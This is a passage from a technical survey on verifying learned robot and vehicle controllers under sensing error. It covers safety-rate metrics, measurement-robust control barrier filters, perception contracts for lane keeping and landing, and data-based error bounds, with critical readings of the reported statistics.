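The cost figures are too uncertain to support this. RCPO and VIA differ in cost by 0.35, and each figure has a spread of about 1.5. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95, so a gap of this size would often arise by chance. The 1.7-point difference in safety rate is large compared with its spread. The data therefore support the more modest claim that the safety rate separates two methods whose costs are indistinguishable.

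A useful safety measure should also agree with the collisions that occur. Among the five methods with a reported cost, ranking by average cost gives the same order as ranking by collisions, except that RCPO and VIA swap places. Ranking by safety rate also produces one swap, between SAC-Lagrangian and CVaR-CPO. On this evidence, neither measure predicts collisions better than the other. (The collision rates are rough themselves. Five seeds and ten routes make 50 runs, in which RCPO's 4% would be two collisions.)

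The safety rate looks like a worse guide to collisions once TD3 is included. TD3 has the second-highest overall rate, 98.4%, but it collided in 15% of runs, nearly four times as often as RCPO. One possible reason is that the rate counts states instead of runs. About 8% of TD3's runs ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, presumably because they reached the limit of 300 steps. Looping in open space, which Amir and colleagues treat as a failure, would raise a policy's safety rate, because a robot that circles until time runs out contributes 300 safe states, while a quick collision adds only a few unsafe ones.

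He and colleagues also trained VIA with three settings for the share of worst runs it considers. When that share fell from 90% to 50%, collisions fell from 12% to 10%, but the overall safety rate also fell, from 98.7% to 97.6%. Both measures were best at 10%, the setting in the table.

### Why safe steps don't add up to a safe run

A single unsafe state can make a run fail, so an average over all the run's states can hide the failure. The reported computing times imply about 91 states per run, so a safety rate of 99.1% means an average of 0.8 unsafe states per run. If unsafe states occurred independently, more than half of all runs would contain at least one.

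The runs that ended in collisions show this. In VIA's collision runs, 94.4% of the states passed the check. In a run of 91 states, that leaves five that failed, which is enough for a collision. The robot may have driven safely for nearly the whole run before it reached a position from which it couldn't recover.

He and colleagues also ran the VIA policy 500 times on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory that matched the simulated arena. It collided in about 40 trials (8%), compared with 1.7% in simulation. The overall safety rate was 99.2%, slightly higher than in simulation. He and colleagues take the stable rate as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real robot. But a safety measure should detect a nearly fivefold increase in collisions, and this one barely changed. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to the difficulty of physical operation, including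 sensor noise and motor delays. The check does not model delays or errors above 0.01.

The check also leaves out how sensing errors accumulate. It considers what an error could do before the next command, but only from the states that the robot visited, not from those that a different command would have led to. A steady error that shifted the turn rate by half the average range would turn the robot by about 12° in 5 s, unless the policy corrected for it. Lin and colleagues follow such sequences of states to the end in their analysis of the aircraft and the rover.

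Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make this distinction central to their classification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Step-wise methods check a single decision, while multi-step methods check the sequence of states that the policy and environment produce together. They note that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. They recommend multi-step methods when a guarantee must cover whole runs, but these methods scale poorly and have no standard benchmarks. Most of the tools they list are step-wise, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Such a tool can still form part of a whole-run analysis, as α,β-CROWN does for the rover.

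The share of runs in which every state passes would be a better measure than the safety rate, and it could be computed from the same data. Each run with a failure would count as one failed run, however long it was, even if 90 states passed and only one failed. This measure would still not be a proof of safety.

### Repairing policies instead of discarding them

Rejecting 778 of 780 policies wastes a lot of training. One alternative is to verify policies during training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a method that computes bounds on the reachable states at every training step and penalises the network when these bounds violate the specification. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadrotor, the resulting policies met their specifications and were quick to verify.

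Another approach is to keep a policy where it is safe and correct it elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that verification can reject a policy but doesn't provide a better action. Its method divides the inputs into safe and possibly unsafe regions and switches on a safety filter only in the possibly unsafe ones.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) apply this to policies that are far too large to verify. A large model takes in the camera image and an instruction in ordinary language and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives the lidar readings and chooses the action. They verify only the small network, but for every possible list of numbers, so the result holds even if the large model represents the scene incorrectly. For indoor navigation, they certified 78.9% of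 the small network's inputs, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe.

With the filter covering the rest, the simulated robots had no collisions. The filter lowered one indoor policy's success rate only from 73.1% to 71.3%, but it lowered another's from 80.1% to 68.2%, although it changed just 1.13% of that policy's moves. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 18 runs with the filter and 11 of 18 without it. It collided in five runs without the filter and in none with it. That is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

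## Safety filters that allow for sensing error: from a Segway to a tracked robot

The filter that kept Corsi and colleagues' simulated robots from colliding checks each of the controller's commands while the robot is running and changes any that could lead to failure. A designer can build the error bound into this check instead of using the bound to choose among finished controllers. The controller can then be an unverified network, because every command passes through the filter.

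### Control barrier functions

Many such filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command only if h falls no faster than c·h per second, where c is a number the designer chooses. This limit shrinks to zero as the system nears the edge, so the system never crosses it.

Take a robot that drives towards a wall, with its speed as the command and its distance d from the wall as h. With c = 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 0.5d, or 2.5 m/s at a distance of 5 m. If the controller requests 2 m/s, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If it requests 4 m/s, the filter sends 2.5 m/s, the nearest permitted command. (If the command is an acceleration, as in the braking car, h has to account for speed too. One choice is the distance that would remain after a full stop, d − v²/2a.)

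For a general system, the filter's condition on a command u is

A(x) + B(x)u ≥ 0

Here A(x) is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero, plus c·h(x), and B(x) is how much one unit of command changes that rate. For the wall, A is 0.5d and B is −1.

### Adding the error bound

The condition uses the true state, but the robot has only an estimate. Suppose it estimates that the wall is 5 m away, which may be too high by up to 1 m. The wall may then be only 4 m away, so the speed limit drops from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s. In general the limit becomes 0.5(d̂ − 1), where d̂ is the estimated distance. Even when the estimate is accurate, the robot now slows to a halt 1 m from the wall, stopping short as the braking car did.

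Dean, Taylor and colleagues derived the general rule in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Let ε be the error bound, and let K_A and K_B be the steepest rates at which A and B change with the state. The true A can then be lower than its value at the estimate by at most εK_A. The true effect of the command can be worse than it appears by at most εK_B|u|. A command is therefore safe for every state within the bound if

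A(x̂) + B(x̂)u ≥ ε(K_A + K_B|u|)

For the wall, K_A is 0.5 and K_B is zero, so the extra term is the 0.5 m/s already subtracted. The size of the command matters when its effect depends on a quantity the robot may have misjudged. If the robot drives at an angle to the wall, a heading error of 0.1 radians can change its closing speed by up to 0.2 m/s at 2 m/s, but by at most 0.05 m/s at 0.5 m/s.

Sometimes no command satisfies this condition. When the estimated distance is below 1 m, the robot's speed limit is negative, so it must reverse, and a robot that can't reverse has no permitted command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues show that if commands can be arbitrarily large, a permitted command exists as long as ε is smaller than at least one of |B(x̂)|/K_B and A(x̂)/K_A. In the first case, a command can be strong enough to outweigh the uncertainty about its effect, and in the second, the system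 is safe with no command.

In practice, the filter is allowed to violate the condition slightly, with a heavy penalty for doing so, so that the computer always returns some command. The robot near the wall would stop. But because the filter can violate the condition, it no longer guarantees safety.

### The simulated Segway

The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway, whose safe set limits how far and how fast it may tip. In one test the sensor always reported a pitch angle 0.2 too low. In another, a map learned from 800 images with noisy labels estimated position and pitch from a fixed camera's images. In each test the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust one, which assumed an error of up to 0.2.

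The largest error in the robust camera run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run. K_A and K_B are also only estimates, based on the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a grid. The comparison is still informative because the ordinary filter failed even though its largest error was smaller, at 0.183.

The designer can also use the tolerable error to decide where to collect training images. In the paper's model of learned perception, the error from noisy labels is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training images. Where the Segway can tolerate only half as much of this error, the designer needs about four times as many images. Cosner and colleagues took the method from simulation to hardware in 2021.

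### Doing without an error bound fixed in advance

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat a wrong estimate as the cause of a wrong command. Suppose an error can change the controller's command by at most D. The effect on h is then at most |B|D, so they add a margin that also grows with |B|:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u ≥ γ₁|B(x̂)| + γ₂|B(x̂)|²

The designer picks γ₁ and γ₂ without knowing the error bound. The margin is zero wherever the command has no effect on h, so if commands are unlimited, every ordinary control barrier function still works. This isn't true of the 2020 version.

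If D is at most γ₁, the system stays in the original safe set. If D is larger but within a second limit, the system may leave that set but stays in a slightly larger one, where c·h never falls below −(D − γ₁)²/4γ₂. For the robot at the wall, an overestimate of 1 m raises the speed limit by 0.5 m/s, so D is 0.5. With γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.1, c·h can fall to −0.1 and h to −0.2, so the robot may end up 20 cm past the line. The designer would have to draw the line at least 20 cm in front of the wall.

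The error bound is still needed, but only to work out what the filter guarantees. Without it, a designer can build the filter but can't say how far in front of the wall to draw the line. The robot that can't reverse is no better off, because its limit is now 0.5d̂ − 0.4, which is negative when the estimated distance is below 80 cm.

Larger margins do not always make a robot safer, because they can make the command change sharply with the estimate, which raises D. They can also stop the robot from doing its job. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor, following a path that swung out beyond the walls, and shifted the estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. The ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot was safe at that level, but it stayed close to the middle of the corridor and barely attempted to follow the path.

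### A tracked robot outdoors

Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, avoid this by having the computer choose γ₁ and γ₂ again fifty times a second. At each step it samples states from within the current error bound and calculates how much the filter's command would vary among them. It then searches a grid of margins for the pair that lets the system stray least from the safe set.

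The outdoor test of the filter used a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform, with two obstacles and an edge it could fall off. The robot estimated its position from a camera and inertial sensors, and the estimator also supplied a continually changing error bound. The table compares four versions of the filter by "deviation period", a measure of how much the robot's task suffered (lower is better).

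| Margin | Deviation period | Result on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen online | 16.6 s | Safe |
| Fixed | 35.8 s | Safe, but braked early and strayed further from the path |
| Smaller at a distance from the edge, whatever the sensing error | 26.3 s | Violated the safety limits |
| None | 26.0 s | Fell off the platform after 24 s |

The version whose margin depended only on distance was safe in simulation, with a deviation period of 25.3 s compared with 26.9 s for the online version. A designer relying on simulation could have chosen it. However, the error bound was constant in simulation but varied on the platform, and this version could not adjust its margin to match.

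The theorem behind the online version assumes a true error bound and the largest possible change in the command. The robot used a 95% confidence interval for the first and a finite sample of states for the second, so neither assumption strictly held. Even if the interval is accurate, one estimate in twenty lies outside it, and drift makes such estimates likely to come in a row. The run is good evidence that adapting the margin improves performance, but weaker evidence that the robot would stay on the platform for a hundred runs.

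### Readings unlike the training data

An error bound measured on familiar images may be far too small in fog. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) therefore widens the margin when a sensor reading looks unfamiliar. The method scores how unfamiliar each reading is and finds the largest ratio of actual error to score on data like the training data. During operation, it multiplies each new reading's score by this ratio to get the error bound for the 2020 filter.

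They tried two scores. One is the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares that network's sensitivity to the new reading with its sensitivity to the training data. A simulated race car was trained to locate small round obstacles by lidar, then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each filter steered it through 1,000 runs.

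| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD score | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, network disagreement | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Network disagreement detected unfamiliar readings slightly better, but its scores rose so steeply that the car often did not pass. In 100 trials with a simulated four-legged robot in dense fog, both adaptive filters cut the collision rate from 97% to zero.

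However, the SCOD margin covered the true distance to the obstacle only about 21% of the time, so the car avoided collisions even though its error bound was usually wrong. One likely reason is that the filter forbids the car even to point at the obstacle, and the car can briefly break that rule without colliding if it turns away in time. The same errors could cause failures in a task with less room to recover.

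Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety, and their method depends on the score to show when something is wrong. If a network is confidently mistaken, as the taxiing aircraft's may have been about the painted strip, the margin stays small. The results also depend heavily on calibration. Yun and Azizan leave out readings with unusual scores when they compute the ratio, and when they kept nearly all of them, the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs, up from 3.9%.

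### Which way round the obstacle?

When a robot can't tell which side of an obstacle it is on, a command that is safe in one case may be dangerous in the other. A filter that requires one command to be safe in every possible state may then leave the robot hesitating in front of the obstacle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) uses the worst possible state for A, the part that doesn't depend on the command, but the estimated state for B. The robot therefore commits to the side its estimate suggests.

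A command computed from the estimated state can be unsafe if it has a different effect at the true state. After computing a command, the filter can check whether the remaining safety margin covers the largest possible difference. If it does, the command is safe for every state within the error bound. Otherwise, safety isn't guaranteed at that moment, and the check doesn't supply a better command.

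Rober and colleagues then trained a neural network to reproduce this filter's margin and adjusted the network in simulated runs, rewarding safety and small changes to the requested commands. The learned version has no formal guarantee. They compared the filters on a simulated drone with twelve state variables and an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. They ran each filter 1,000 times at each error level, with a random error held constant during each run. The "one command for all states" filter in the table is an earlier design that they call the Duality CBF.

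| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Time to goal, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Margin chosen online | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all states | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
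| Worst-case A | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

At the lower error level, almost any filter is adequate. At the higher level, the position error can exceed the obstacle's radius, and the online method of Daş and colleagues does no better than a small fixed margin. When errors are large, that method guarantees only that the robot stays within an enlarged safe set, which here extends into the obstacle. The safe filters took at most 0.18 s longer than the ordinary one on this task, but the filter that requires one command for all states failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of runs. It also takes 45 ms to compute a command, which would be too slow for a robot that needs fifty commands a second.

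They also ran a four-legged Unitree Go2 past two obstacles. Its odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot was safe in all ten trials with the learned margin and in seven out of ten with the ordinary filter. This agrees with the simulations but is weak evidence by itself, because even if the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten.

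### Staying where a safe command exists

None of these filters ensures that a permitted command will still exist a few seconds later. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) addresses this problem. It assumes that an estimator supplies a set of states certain to contain the true state.

They first point out that the filter can ignore any state in this set that lies outside the safe set, because a working filter never lets the system get there. When the robot's estimated distance from the wall is 50 cm, the smallest distance the filter has to consider is now zero instead of −50 cm, so it permits the robot to stand still.

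In other cases, no command satisfies the safety condition for every state the system might be in. One of their examples is an unstable system, ẋ = x + u, that has to stay between −1 and 1, with h = 1 − x² and c = 1. If the estimate is 0 and may be wrong by 0.7, the state may be 0.7, which requires a command below about −0.34, or −0.7, which requires one above about 0.34. Changing c to 2 lets the system move towards the edge faster while it is still some way off, so a command of zero satisfies both conditions. But if the error can reach 1, the system may be at either edge, and no value of c helps.

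A system can also start in a state where a safe command exists and drift into one where none does. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulate this with two state variables and an error of up to 0.5 in each. The problem arises where B changes sign, because a push that helps on one side harms on the other. They add a second barrier that keeps B above a small positive number, so that pushing in one direction always helps. If the second barrier has the same problem, they add a third, and so on. For certain classes of system, they prove that this process ends and that a safe command then exists at every later moment, however large the error set. In their simulations, the trajectories avoided the region without safe commands.

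The guarantee restricts the system to one side of a region that would be safe with accurate sensing. It also assumes a single command of unlimited size. In the example, B may be as small as 0.1, so making up a shortfall of 3 in A takes a command of 30. If the motor can't deliver that much, it can't carry out any permitted command.

### Filtering or choosing a verified controller

A safety filter may have no permitted command to issue, and the designer may discover this only when the vehicle is on the road. A verified controller always issues some command, and the verification covers exactly the commands it will issue, including any limits on the motors. If the controller fails verification, the designer learns this before the vehicle moves.

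When the controller is complicated, filtering is easier than verification because a filter needs no analysis of the controller. Bounding the commands of the rover's small network took half an hour, and each new network would need its own analysis. The drone's learned filter took 0.57 ms per step with twelve state variables. But someone has to supply a suitable h for the filter, which is simple for avoiding a wall and much harder for an unstable machine with weak motors. Reachability analysis doesn't need an h because it computes the set of safe starting states itself.

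Changing the gains and adding a filter also reduce performance in different situations. If a designer replaces the taxiing aircraft's gains because they fail at a large sensing error, the new gains steer the aircraft everywhere, even in the middle of the runway, where the old ones were harmless. A filter would leave the old gains in control there and intervene only near the edge. But because it evaluates each command by its immediate effect on h, it may override a command whose effect the controller would have corrected a second later. With large margins, it may also hold the system back when the sensing error is small, as it did in the corridor. Rober and colleagues compare filters only with one another, so their results don't show which approach reduces performance less on a given task.

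The designer can also combine a safety filter with verification. A filter with fixed margins that uses only the latest estimate turns each estimate into one command, just as a steering law does. For a system with few state variables, Lin and colleagues' method could therefore verify the controller and its filter together, with c, γ₁ and γ₂ as the parameters to choose. The analysis would follow whole runs under the worst errors, so it could show that margins smaller than the filter's theorem requires are safe. It would also cover the moments when no command satisfies the condition and the filter has to send one anyway.

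## Lane keeping and drone landing: deriving how much sensing error a controller tolerates

The verification of the taxiing aircraft and most of the safety filters started from an error bound. A designer can instead start from a controller and a safe region, compute how wrong the estimates may be before the system could leave that region, and then check whether the real perception system stays within this tolerance.

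The car that brakes for a wall when its estimated distance falls to 11.5 m needs 10 m to stop. Suppose it receives ten estimates a second and travels 1 m between them. At a true distance of 30 m, any estimate is harmless, because one that is too long doesn't delay necessary braking and one that is too short only makes the car stop early. To guarantee that the car stops in time, the last estimate before it comes within 10 m of the wall must be no higher than 11.5 m. If the car receives that estimate at exactly 10 m, it can be 1.5 m too long, but at just under 11 m it can be only about half a metre too long. A single error bound for the whole approach would therefore have to be half a metre, even though much larger errors are harmless further out.

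### Conformance and correctness

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a *perception contract* as a map M that assigns each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates and meets two conditions. Let h(x, e) be the estimate the perception system produces in state x under environmental conditions e, such as lighting or fog.

*Conformance* means that h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration.

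*Correctness* means that the system stays in the safe region even if the controller receives the most harmful estimate in M(x) at every moment.

If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, provided that the states considered include every state it can reach. Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but safety harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, conformance is certain, but hardly any controller is safe. At the other extreme, where M(x) contains only the true value, any controller that works with perfect sensing is safe, but no real camera conforms.

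A computer can prove correctness because correctness depends only on the controller, the vehicle's motion and the chosen sets. Conformance also depends on a large neural network and on how rain or a worn lane marking changes a camera image, and nobody has a complete formula for that. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) therefore proves correctness for the system with the allowed sets in place of the camera, then uses samples of the real perception system to estimate how often its output falls outside those sets.

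The proof is therefore conditional on the neural network's errors staying within their bounds. In 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* credited Sayan Mitra's research group, where Hsieh did this work, with proving the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft. But Mitra offers only a "statistical guarantee" that a given network keeps to its bounds. The article compares the method to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph, so a driver who stays 5 mph below the limit will never speed. The proof shows that this margin is enough if the error stays within 5 mph, but only measurement can show whether it does.

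### The tolerance of a lane-keeping controller

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had earlier computed such sets for a simulated electric car. It drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A neural network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software converts them into two numbers. These are the distance d from the car to the lane's centre line and the angle ψ from the car's heading to the lane's direction, both positive to the left. The car then steers at an angle of

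δ = ψ + arctan(0.45·d/2.8)

up to a limit of 35° either way. Hsieh and colleagues require that the tracking error, √(d² + ψ²) with d in metres and ψ in radians, never grows from one tenth of a second to the next. A car that starts near the centre line then stays in its lane.

Suppose the car is 1 m left of the centre line and parallel to it, so d = −1 and ψ = 0. With accurate estimates, it steers 9.1° to the right. Any turn to the right reduces the tracking error, so the estimated angle can be up to 9.1° too far left, or the estimated distance wrong by up to 1 m, before the car turns left and increases the error. At 10 cm from the centre line, these tolerances shrink to 0.9° and 10 cm. A car exactly on the line and parallel to it must steer straight ahead, which leaves almost no room for error.

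Hsieh and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the tolerance for whole ranges of states. They divide the states by offset and heading into as many as 160 cells, and place a disc of allowed estimates around the network's typical estimate for each state. They locate the disc's centre with a linear fit to the camera data, so it includes any bias in the network, and derive the radius from the safety requirement. The program finds the estimate nearest the centre that would make the tracking error grow from some state in the cell, and the radius is set just short of that distance. CBMC, a tool that verifies C code, then confirms that the controller's code meets the requirement for every estimate in the discs.

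The disc excludes some errors that the controller could tolerate, because it treats a metre and a radian as equal distances. In the example at 1 m, with an unbiased network, the largest disc has a radius of about 0.16. It allows an angle error of 9° but a distance error of only 16 cm, although the controller could tolerate a full metre. Hsieh and colleagues note that the method also works with rescaled coordinates, which would turn the disc into a better-fitting ellipse.

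### How often real estimates fell inside

The team tested each cell with at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They call the share of estimates inside the discs *precision*. With the finest division, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. It was higher when the test included only two-lane roads, since the network's estimates then varied less.

Precision was close to zero around the centre of the lane because the requirement tolerates almost no sensing error there, although the camera is no worse there than elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, under which the tracking error may grow as long as it stays below 1.27. At 10 cm from the centre line, no steering command can push the error past 1.27 within a tenth of a second, so any estimate is acceptable. The cells of low precision around the centre disappeared.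 Low precision remained in two corners of the map, which they regard as the truly unsafe states. The computed tolerance therefore depends on how the designer proves safety as well as on the controller, and an overly strict requirement can give an adequate camera a precision close to zero.

Hsieh and colleagues warn that a precision of 90% doesn't mean the car is safe 90% of the time. Their test images came evenly from all states and environments in the range, whereas a real car encounters some far more often than others. One run also contains many estimates, as with the taxiing aircraft's error coverage. If each of the 30 estimates in a three-second run had an independent 0.9 probability of falling inside its disc, all 30 would do so in only 4% of runs. The other runs could still be safe, but the proof wouldn't cover them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based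 Autonomy* (2025) treats validating the guarantee in the deployment setting as a separate problem from proving safety.

### Landing an aircraft in changing light

Li and colleagues reverse the order in which Hsieh and colleagues build the sets. They choose the radius from data, so that the sets contain a given share of the estimates, and then check correctness. If the check fails, they narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. Their algorithm, DaRePC, works as follows:

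1. It samples states and environments, fits the typical estimate, and fits a radius that covers the desired share of errors.
2. It computes every state that the aircraft could reach if it received any of the allowed estimates.
3. If all these states are safe, it stops and returns the contract. If at some moment all of them are unsafe, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
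4. Otherwise, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fits the contract again.

In the main case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up and must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway from about −6° to 34°.

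For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a safe range of lighting after 12 rounds. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region of nearly normal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. But at the same sun angles, it kept ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness. Testing brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

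The other case study is a simulated drone with twelve state variables that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance. The algorithm approved a region around clear, bright conditions for a very small set of starting states.

| Task | Estimates inside the allowed sets | Safe runs in approved conditions | Safe runs in removed conditions |
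|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Drone race | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The runs show that the algorithm separates good conditions from bad ones fairly well. They are weaker evidence of safety, because 30 safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. One of the 30 stayed safe but left the set of states that should have contained every landing. Li and colleagues also use a sampling formula that assumes the contract was chosen before sampling, but they fit the contract to the same samples. This seems to have done little harm, since 98.6% of the estimates in the simulated landings fell inside the allowed sets.

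Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conformance figures hold only if the vehicle encounters states and environments as often as they appear in the samples. All their images came from simulators. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on landing, uses Google Earth images as well as rendered ones.

### Landing a real drone

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a drone in flight doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore learns the reverse map, from an estimate to a set that should contain the true state. The paper tests this on a real quadcopter that has to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm square and 5 cm high at the landing pad. A camera estimates the pad's position, and a small neural network trained on 5,000 measurements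 surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise, it flies towards the pad and measures again.

The controller landed the drone safely in all ten trials, while a version that always relied on its first measurement failed in nine. That version is a weak baseline, and Sun and colleagues didn't test a simple rule to measure again from close up, which might have worked just as well.

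Most of the error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. With the one-image camera buffer used in training, the pad lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the buffer to five images, so that the images arrived later, the rate rose to 11.05%. The pad and the camera had not changed, so a conformance test of the image-processing software alone would not have detected the increase.

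### Redesigning the controller along with the error model

If the perception system doesn't conform, the designer can improve it or look for a controller that tolerates larger errors. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for such a controller. The method starts with a model in which perception is perfect and chooses controller settings that are safe in this model. It then runs the controller with the real perception software in a driving simulator and searches for failures. It adds the perception errors from failed runs to the model and chooses new settings, repeating until the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts.

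In one study, a car has to stay within 1 m of the lane's centre. A compass measures its heading accurately, but a camera estimates its offset from the centre. The steering command is p₁ times the heading plus p₂ times the estimated offset. The method started with p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. After 11 failed runs, it arrived at p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and the search found no more failures with these gains.

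The ratio of the gains explains the improvement. The car stops turning when its heading equals −p₂/p₁ times the estimated offset. An offset error of 10 cm therefore shifts the heading it settles at by 0.16 radians (9°) with the first gains, but only 0.016 radians (0.9°) with the final ones. A high heading gain was one cause of failure for the taxiing aircraft because its camera could misjudge the heading, but this car can rely on its compass.

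In the second study, a car has to stop for traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, but the controller uses the estimate only when it is below a threshold. Until then, it slows the car to a moderate speed. In the runs that failed with the first threshold, 25 m, the network placed distant cones much too close, and the car slowed so abruptly that the car behind ran into it. In some later failures, a broken-down car had nearly the same colour as the cones. The final threshold was 16.5 m, with a moderate speed of 7.6 m/s. At the maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², the car needs 11.6 m to stop from that speed, which leaves a margin of about 5 m.

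A higher threshold was always safer for the car that braked for a wall. If the failure set also includes a rear-end collision, underestimates are dangerous too, and the threshold can be too high.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their final search is not a proof. Their model also assumes zero error wherever no failed run has supplied data, so it isn't sound. But their method needs little data. In the lane-keeping study, 11 failures were enough to find better gains, and those failures had not appeared in uniformly random data. A designer could use this loop to propose a controller and then compute allowed sets for it as Hsieh and colleagues do.

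### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) keep both the controller and the perception system and correct the estimates while the car is driving, whereas a safety filter changes the controller's command. From each estimate, a neural network produces a set of states that the car might be in. The program picks the riskiest state, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane, and passes it to the controller as the true state.

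They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle 20 m away also stops for one at 30 m. It is doubtful for steering. If the car may be 1 m left of the centre line or 0.9 m right of it, the program assumes it is on the left and steers right, which is wrong if the car is on the right.

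Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect sensing, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception software. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and those 33 runs took 2.8% longer on average than the same runs with perfect sensing.

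In the 12 remaining scenarios, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the computed set, and they attribute the failures to this lack of conformance. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time on test data, so many of the 33 successful runs probably had such moments too. The results differ widely between the controllers. The table covers the 15 bad-weather scenarios for each controller, and the last column gives the average extra time over the three roads in the mildest bad weather, where every controller succeeded.

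| Steering method | Safe with perfect sensing | Safe without correction | Safe with correction | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead | 15 | 0 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Stanley, as in the lane-keeping study | 15 | 0 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 0 | 15 | 3.7% |

All three controllers used the same perception software and correction. Their failure counts may have differed because they steered the car through states where the sets were not equally accurate, or because some recovered better from a wrong estimate. A designer who couldn't improve the camera could have prevented nine of the 12 remaining failures by switching from Pure Pursuit to the simplified method, which would have worsened driving time by less than two percentage points.

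## Error bounds estimated from data: statistical guarantees for the taxiing aircraft

Miao and colleagues' correction failed in runs where the true state lay outside the set their network had computed. Any guarantee that relies on an error bound can fail in the same way, when the real error exceeds the bound. Nobody knows the largest error a camera network can make, because a runway can't be photographed in every kind of light and weather, so designers estimate the bound from a sample of images. They then need to know how often real errors will exceed it during a run, and whether the sample still resembles the conditions the vehicle meets.

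### From one frame to a whole run

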